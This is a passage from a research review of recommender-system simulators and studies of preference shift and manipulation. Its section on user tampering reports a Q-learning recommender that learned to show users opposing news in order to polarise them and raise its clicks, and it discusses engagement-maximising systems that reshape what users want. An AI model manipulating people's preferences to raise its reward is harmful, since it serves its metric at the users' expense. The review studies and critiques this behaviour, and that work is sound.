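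In their model, each provider has a viability threshold, the amount of engagement it needs in order to stay. A provider that falls short leaves for good. Their example has six users and three providers spaced along a line. Each provider needs two users per period, and a user's reward is 2 minus the distance to the provider. A small number *ε*, here taken to be 0.1, sets how strongly the third and fifth users prefer their favourite provider.

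The myopic policy sends three users to the first provider, two to the second and one to the third, for a total reward of 10.2. The third provider leaves because it has only one user. That user then has to go to the second provider, for a reward of 0, and the total falls to 8.2 per period from then on. A better policy moves the third user to the second provider and the fifth user to the third provider. Each of them loses 0.2 per period, but all three providers survive and the total stays at 9.8, so this policy's cumulative reward is higher by the end of the second period.

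To find such matches in general, Mladenov, Creager and colleagues set up an optimisation problem. In the simple case where each user *u* makes one request per period, it is

$$\max_{\pi,y}\ \sum_{u,c}\pi_{u,c}\,r(u,c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_c \pi_{u,c}=1,\quad \pi_{u,c}\le y_c,\quad \sum_u \pi_{u,c}\ge \nu_c\,y_c$$

Here $r(u,c)$ is the user's reward from provider *c*, $\pi_{u,c}$ is the share of the user's requests that go to that provider, and $\nu_c$ is the provider's threshold. The variable $y_c$ is 1 if the provider stays and 0 if it leaves. The constraints give every user a match, forbid matches with providers who have left, and require each remaining provider to reach its threshold. The objective includes only users' rewards, so the policy supports a provider only when doing so benefits users overall.

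Solving the problem exactly is too slow at scale because there are too many possible sets of providers. The method therefore lets each $y_c$ take any value between 0 and 1, solves the resulting linear program, and rounds the answer. The same matching then works in every period, assuming that users' tastes stay stable and the number of requests of each kind always equals the number the model predicts.

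The tests used 50 providers and about 4,500 simulated users. The reward was the negative of the distance between request and provider, so 0 was the highest possible score. The method improved most on the myopic policy when some topics were popular and others niche. In that case, average welfare rose from −5.68 to −3.40, and the number of surviving providers from 34.4 to 42.0. When topics were equally popular, welfare rose from −2.41 to −1.23 and survivors from 43.8 to 48.0.

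A further test, with about 900 users, measured individual users' regret, which is the gap between what they get and what they would get from a policy designed for them alone. The recommender made several recommendations per period, and a discount *γ* set how much each one was worth to the user compared with the one before.

| *γ* | Policy | Average welfare | Largest regret | Providers left, of 50 |
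|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Myopic | 13.49 | 10.17 | 11.8 |
| 0.1 | Matching | 18.02 | 7.24 | 47.2 |
| 0.51 | Myopic | 23.08 | 17.40 | 11.8 |
| 0.51 | Matching | 30.44 | 14.19 | 44.8 |
| 1.0 | Myopic | 48.59 | 36.62 | 11.8 |
| 1.0 | Matching | 63.62 | 37.89 | 34.2 |

Matching raised average welfare by about a third at every discount. When later recommendations mattered little to users, the recommender could use them to support small providers with almost no harm to users. Even the user with the largest regret was then closer to their ideal than under the myopic policy. When every recommendation counted equally, the largest regret was slightly higher than under the myopic policy. A histogram from another simulation also shows some of the best-off users losing utility. Mladenov, Creager and colleagues call the outcome fairer in a utilitarian sense, meaning that the average is higher. Someone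 who cares more about individual losses can add a penalty for the largest regret to the optimisation.

Further simulations used film ratings from MovieLens and follower data from Twitter. Matching again sustained more providers and raised average utility. The tastes came from real people, but the thresholds and the rule for leaving did not, and in the MovieLens version each "provider" was a single film. A policy that picked providers at random, favouring those with higher affinity, did worse than the myopic one. The variety it added did not keep niche providers going, because each needed enough users to reach a threshold.

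The method assumes that the recommender knows every user's tastes and every provider's threshold, and that providers don't respond strategically. A provider who knew about the policy might threaten to leave in order to get more recommendations. Mladenov, Creager and colleagues also assume that maximising users' utility maximises engagement in the long run. The chocolate-and-kale model is a counterexample, since the mix of items that produced the most engagement left users less satisfied than kale alone.

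In both this study and the white paper's provider experiment, users' underlying interests stay fixed, and all long-term effects come from changes in what is available. A recommender that narrowed the catalogue and also shifted users' tastes towards the mainstream items that remained might score well on average utility. RecSim NG has the components to model this, but neither experiment combined them.

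### Speed and upkeep

Simulating whole populations takes a lot of computation, and fitting a model to data means simulating or scoring them many times. RecSim NG therefore updates many users in parallel. Mladenov and Hsu write that it automatically uses all the host machine's processor cores and can also run on TPUs, Google's specialised chips for machine learning.

Development stopped about a year after the white paper. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the repository for Google Research's *RecSim NG* (2021) last changed on 26 April 2022, one day after the release of version 0.1.2. The repository for the original RecSim, described in Google Research's *A Configurable Recommender Systems Simulation Platform* (2019), last changed on 3 January 2022. As of August 2025, the index showed no commits or issue activity in either repository over the previous 90 days, although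 Google had not formally archived them. A package called "recsim-v2" appeared in November 2024, but a different account published it from the one that publishes RecSim NG.

RecSim still has more users than RecSim NG. The index counted 167 downloads of RecSim in a month and 37 of RecSim NG. Installing either one today may take some work. RecSim's ready-built package is for Python 2, which has been unsupported since 2020. RecSim NG's installation file lists TensorFlow, Edward2 and other libraries without specifying versions, so a fresh installation can fetch releases newer than the code's last update.

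## What the simulators contribute to research on manipulation and preference shift

In the environment that Ie and colleagues built for SlateQ, a recommender that plans ahead can raise total engagement by strengthening a viewer's existing taste for one of the better topics. Google's researchers count this as a long-term gain. It is also a warning to people who study manipulation, because the recommender has changed what someone wants as a way to raise engagement.

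### The argument over shifting interests

The shift in viewers' tastes is arguably a gain. Satisfaction in this model depends only on quality, so a viewer who moves to better topics is better off. A recommender also can't leave tastes alone, because whatever it shows will have some effect on them, and a push towards better videos seems preferable to an accidental push towards something else.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) object to using engagement as the reward because it assigns no value to a change in preferences. A recommender could completely replace a user's preferences and still score well if the user stayed engaged. Some preferences are also easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because the catalogue has more items that suit them or because strong tastes produce more engagement than mild ones.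 A recommender that maximises long-run engagement therefore has an incentive to move users towards those preferences, whether or not they are good to have.

Both arguments can be true of the same code. In SlateQ's environment, better videos use up less of the time budget, so recommending videos that are good for the viewer also raises total engagement. If a developer reversed that rule so that worse videos kept people watching longer, the same algorithm with the same reward would gain more reward by strengthening tastes for the 14 poor topics. SlateQ's benefit to users therefore depends on a link between quality and engagement that its developers wrote into the environment. That link holds only partly in the chocolate-and-kale model, and only data from real services can show how often it holds in practice.

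### A recommender that learned to polarise

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, worry about recommenders that exploit what they call user tampering. A recommender does this if the policy it learns differs, in any situation, from the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences.

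Nobody can make this comparison with real users, but a researcher can make it in a simulator such as RecSim by switching off the part of the transition model that shifts users' interests, retraining the recommender and seeing what changes. The definition of tampering doesn't depend on whether users end up better or worse off, so a recommender that cultivated a taste for good documentaries because this lengthened sessions would also be tampering.

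Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote their own small simulation rather than using RecSim. In it, a recommender makes 30 recommendations, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing news source. Each user has a probability of clicking on each source. For the "strong left" user, these start at 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The recommender sees only how often it has recommended each source and how often the user clicked. An article from the opposing side raises a user's probability of clicking on articles from their own side, up to 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

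A recommender could get more clicks by exploiting the rule. If it showed the strong-left user only left-wing articles and did not change the user, it would get an expected 12 clicks. Suppose that eight right-wing articles were enough to bring the user to the maximum. Those eight would produce about 0.8 clicks and the remaining 22 recommendations would produce 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

The algorithm was ordinary Q-learning, trained on five types of user. Kasirzadeh and Evans then ran 10,000 sessions with each type. With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session showing centrist and left-wing articles to identify their preferences. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing articles, despite few clicks, and in the second half it mostly showed left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist, whom it could not polarise,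 it followed the user's existing preferences. The same three phases appeared with users who were not in its training data.

A crude comparison policy chose at random for the first ten recommendations and then always used the source that had done best. It earned similar rewards, which Kasirzadeh and Evans take as evidence that policies that don't tamper with users can do about as well. But ten random choices include, on average, more than three articles from the opposing side, so this policy polarises users by accident. We therefore can't infer from its score what a policy that avoided polarisation altogether would earn.

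Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a version of Q-learning that provably converges to the best available policy. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that tampering increases reward under the simulation's rules, and that a standard algorithm will learn to tamper without anyone programming it to. The experiment doesn't measure the size of the effect in real people, and they say that their model of polarisation is greatly simplified.

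A recommender's operator might also want to change users' opinions. Sparr's master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), explores this with recommenders rewarded for polarising or depolarising users. Sparr borrowed ideas from RecSim and RecoGym but ran neither, instead writing a new environment based on models of how political opinions spread. Sparr considers what might become feasible and does not claim that anyone is doing it now.

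### Comparing users with who they might have become

Carroll and colleagues wanted to predict, before deployment, how a new recommender would change its users. A simulation with hand-written user dynamics, like those in RecSim's environments, can predict this only if its author guessed correctly how people change. Carroll and colleagues instead trained a neural network to learn the dynamics from logs.

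The network estimates the user's current preferences from the slates and choices so far. A choice model turns the estimate into a prediction of the next choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match what users chose. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers let the recommender pick a slate, draw a choice from the network's prediction, add both to the history and repeat.

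Checking such forecasts requires users whose true preferences are known, so Carroll and colleagues built their own simulator. Its users follow hand-written rules, but the network was trained only on slates and choices, as it would be on a real service, using 7,500 histories of ten steps each. Preferences and items are directions on a circle, and an item appeals most to a user whose preference points the same way. Users' preferences start at around 130 degrees, and users tend to adopt preferences that they expect future slates to satisfy. Users with preferences near 80 degrees, and especially near 270 degrees, choose more predictably, which makes them easier to please.

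Carroll and colleagues use "safe shifts" rather than a definition of manipulation. They trust these shifts not to be especially harmful, and they flag any policy whose users end up far from them. The first reference point is the user's starting preferences. The second is the preferences the same user would have developed with a random recommender, which stands in for having no recommender.

The penalised recommender then maximises the total of three scores for each item $x_t$ that the user chooses:

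$$x_t^{\top}u_t \;+\; x_t^{\top}u_0 \;+\; x_t^{\top}u_t^{\mathrm{rnd}}$$

Here $u_t$ is what the user wants now, $u_0$ is what they wanted at the start, and $u_t^{\mathrm{rnd}}$ is what they would want after random recommendations. If a recommender turns a cooking enthusiast into a boxing fan, a boxing video gets a high first score and a low second score. The table shows results for recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, with their true dynamics.

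| Score | Myopic | Long-term | Myopic, penalised | Long-term, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random slates | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Combined | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement by moving users into one region of the circle. With random slates, most users drifted the other way. The negative scores mean that users were choosing items they would, on balance, have disliked under their earlier preferences or the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction, though less strongly, so a short-sighted recommender can still be harmful.

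Carroll and colleagues describe the loss from the penalty as slight, but the long-term recommender lost about 30% of its engagement, which a commercial service would notice. The penalised recommender was trained to maximise the combined score, so the score's rise from 6.33 to 16.05 shows that the training worked. Whether users are better off depends on how good the two reference points are.

The learned network held up fairly well as a substitute for the true dynamics. A penalised recommender trained on the network's simulated users scored 15.52 with the "real" ones, and an unpenalised one scored 3.36. The network ranked the two correctly, but it predicted a score of 7.17 for the unpenalised recommender, more than twice the true figure. Such an overestimate is worrying in a safety check because it makes the harmful policy look milder than it is.

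The method also relies on strong assumptions. It needs a correct choice model, though moderate errors in the model did little harm in the tests. As with RecSim NG's fitted users, different preferences can produce identical choices. The log must also contain varied recommendations, and few real services could supply one like the log used in the tests. Half of the simulated histories came from a policy that showed the same slate as the random recommender 80% of the time, so the network was trained on plenty of behaviour close to the baseline it had to predict.

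The random baseline is questionable. Random slates reflect the catalogue, which in RecSim NG's provider experiment was partly the result of earlier recommendations. The starting preferences have a different problem, since people change their minds for reasons unrelated to any recommender. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe a user who becomes interested in politics independently and would be poorly served by a system that kept relying on the old preferences. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes. It would probably also penalise a recommender for leading viewers to better topics, which Google's researchers count as a success.

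### Expert judgement inside RecSim

Another option is to specify which content is good and reward the recommender for showing it. *FEBR* (Lechiakh, 2021) takes this approach in RecSim itself, using the interest-evolution environment for users and a second environment for experts, who rate videos for pedagogy, accuracy, importance and entertainment.

FEBR chooses videos using inverse reinforcement learning, rather than simply recommending the highest-rated ones. This technique works backwards from someone's behaviour to a reward function that would explain it. From 100 runs by each of ten simulated experts, the algorithm infers what the experts seem to be aiming for and computes a policy that pursues it. For each user, the system looks for a recorded situation in which an expert had similar interests and similar videos to choose from, and shows the slate the policy would have picked there.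 If it finds no close match, it shows a random slate.

Over 3,000 simulated sessions, FEBR's users watched videos of higher average quality than users of four other recommenders, including full-slate Q-learning. Total watch time was almost the same as for the best of the four. A recommender that picked at random from well-rated videos lost watch time because it ignored users' interests.

This result about matching is useful because it suggests that a system can apply an expert's standards without ignoring the user's tastes. But it depends on reliable experts, and the experts here were simulated and assumed by Lechiakh to be reliable. Three of the rival recommenders also used a different definition of quality, based on how attractive a video is to the average user, and the comparison treats the two definitions as the same. The evaluation covers quality and watch time, but not users' final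 interests.

### How much depends on the user model

RecSim's developers can answer the complaint that their simulated users are unrealistic by saying that they built them to test algorithms under stated assumptions, not to predict people. Kasirzadeh and Evans defend their polarisation rule similarly, saying that they wanted an environment where tampering was possible to see whether an algorithm would discover it.

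Simulation can support a conditional claim about manipulation. If a recommender polarises simulated users, an engineer learns that the algorithm can exploit the simulated mechanism of preference shift where real users have it and it is strong enough to increase the algorithm's reward. Simulation alone can't establish whether real users have it.

The choice of assumptions can determine the outcome. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) turn three psychological effects into rules for how preferences change. Let *π* be the user's preferences, *v* the recommended item and *γ* the speed of change.

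- Under mere exposure, people come to like what they see often, and preferences move by *γ*(*v* − *π*). RecSim NG's rule for interests takes this form if every item is equally good.
- Under operant conditioning, preferences move towards items that turn out better than the user expected and away from those that turn out worse.
- Under hedonic adaptation, preferences drift back to a personal baseline whatever the recommender shows.

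Suppose a user starts at 0, with a baseline of 0, and sees an item at 1 ten times, with *γ* = 0.1. Mere exposure moves the user to 0.65, while hedonic adaptation leaves them at 0. In the simulations, operant conditioning produced swings in which users who were always shown the best-scoring item grew keener until their expectations caught up, then lost almost all interest. A researcher who tests a recommender on only one of these kinds of user could easily credit the recommender with an effect that comes from the user model.

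Curmei and colleagues apply the same scrutiny to an earlier version of Carroll and colleagues' work. They object that the paper takes from economics the idea that people choose convenient preferences, but never discusses whether it fits people using a recommender. (Dylan Hadfield-Menell is an author of both papers.) They also reject models in which repeated recommendations make a preference grow without limit, because no real person's interest in a topic grows that way.

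One experiment tests a recommender that shows only items in the direction the user's preferences have just moved. When preferences are fixed, it does worse than a standard method. When mere exposure shifts preferences, it beats the standard method on both engagement and variety, because it keeps moving users around the space of possible tastes. This matters for judging recommenders because variety is a common remedy for narrow recommendations, and this recommender achieves it by deliberately changing what people want.

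Curmei and colleagues did not test their three rules on data from a real service, and say doing so is the necessary next step. They cite audits of real recommenders that did not find the strong extremism and polarisation that theoretical models predict.

### Checking simulated users against real ones

When Google released RecSim NG, its developers had fitted user models only to simulated data. In *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024) later used it to train models on logs from YouTube Music. New users of the service see a scrolling list of artists, select the ones they like and stop when they want. The researchers trained one neural network to generate realistic musical tastes, which they inferred from what people listened to afterwards. A second network predicts whether a user with given tastes will select or skip each artist, and when they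 will stop.

They then tried out a new policy for choosing which artists to show. The table gives its effect relative to the old policy, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Test | Users | Artists selected | Artists shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live experiment | about 134,000 | −0.76% (−5.05 to 3.04) | −1.25% (−3.57 to 1.07) |
| Simulation | 200,000 | +1.36% (−0.11 to 2.83) | −1.02% (−1.74 to −0.31) |
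| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17% (−0.03 to 2.36) | −0.78% (−1.15 to −0.41) |

The simulation came closer to the launch figures than the live experiment did, which is impressive because the models had learned only from users of the old policy. The effects are small, though, and every interval for selections includes zero. In a second test, the simulation ranked three settings of another policy in the same order as a large live trial for artists selected, but got the order wrong for artists shown.

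Hsu and colleagues have shown that a model built with RecSim NG can predict some real behaviour within a single sign-up session. The model therefore doesn't need to predict how anyone's taste in music changes over a year. The researchers also warn that such predictions are trustworthy only if the new policy isn't radically different from those in the logs. A recommender that led people into unfamiliar tastes could easily break that condition.

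Simulators built on language models offer more varied behaviour. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) presents ContextSim, which gives each simulated user a personality, a memory and a daily schedule. For example, a user might look for travel accessories because they have a trip coming up. The researchers also train the language model to explain why a real person made each recorded choice, so that it can apply the same reasoning to new items.

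In a test of ContextSim, 1,000 simulated users each tried to pick out the films that their real counterpart had interacted with. When half of the candidates were genuine, the simulated users were right 82% of the time, against 79% for SimUSER, a 2025 simulator. With nine decoys for every genuine film, they recognised only 38% of the genuine ones, and their accuracy fell to 71%, below the 90% they would have scored by rejecting every film. ContextSim's errors in predicting film ratings were about 10% smaller than SimUSER's. It also scored 4.6 out of 5 for resembling a human, but the judge was GPT-4o, another language model.

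Bougie and colleagues report that a recommender tuned on ContextSim's simulated users got more engagement from real users. That is stronger evidence than a language model's opinion, but the value of engagement as a measure is disputed. ContextSim's users update their memories with notes on their evolving tastes, but the tests of film recognition, ratings and human likeness don't measure whether those tastes evolve as a real person's would.
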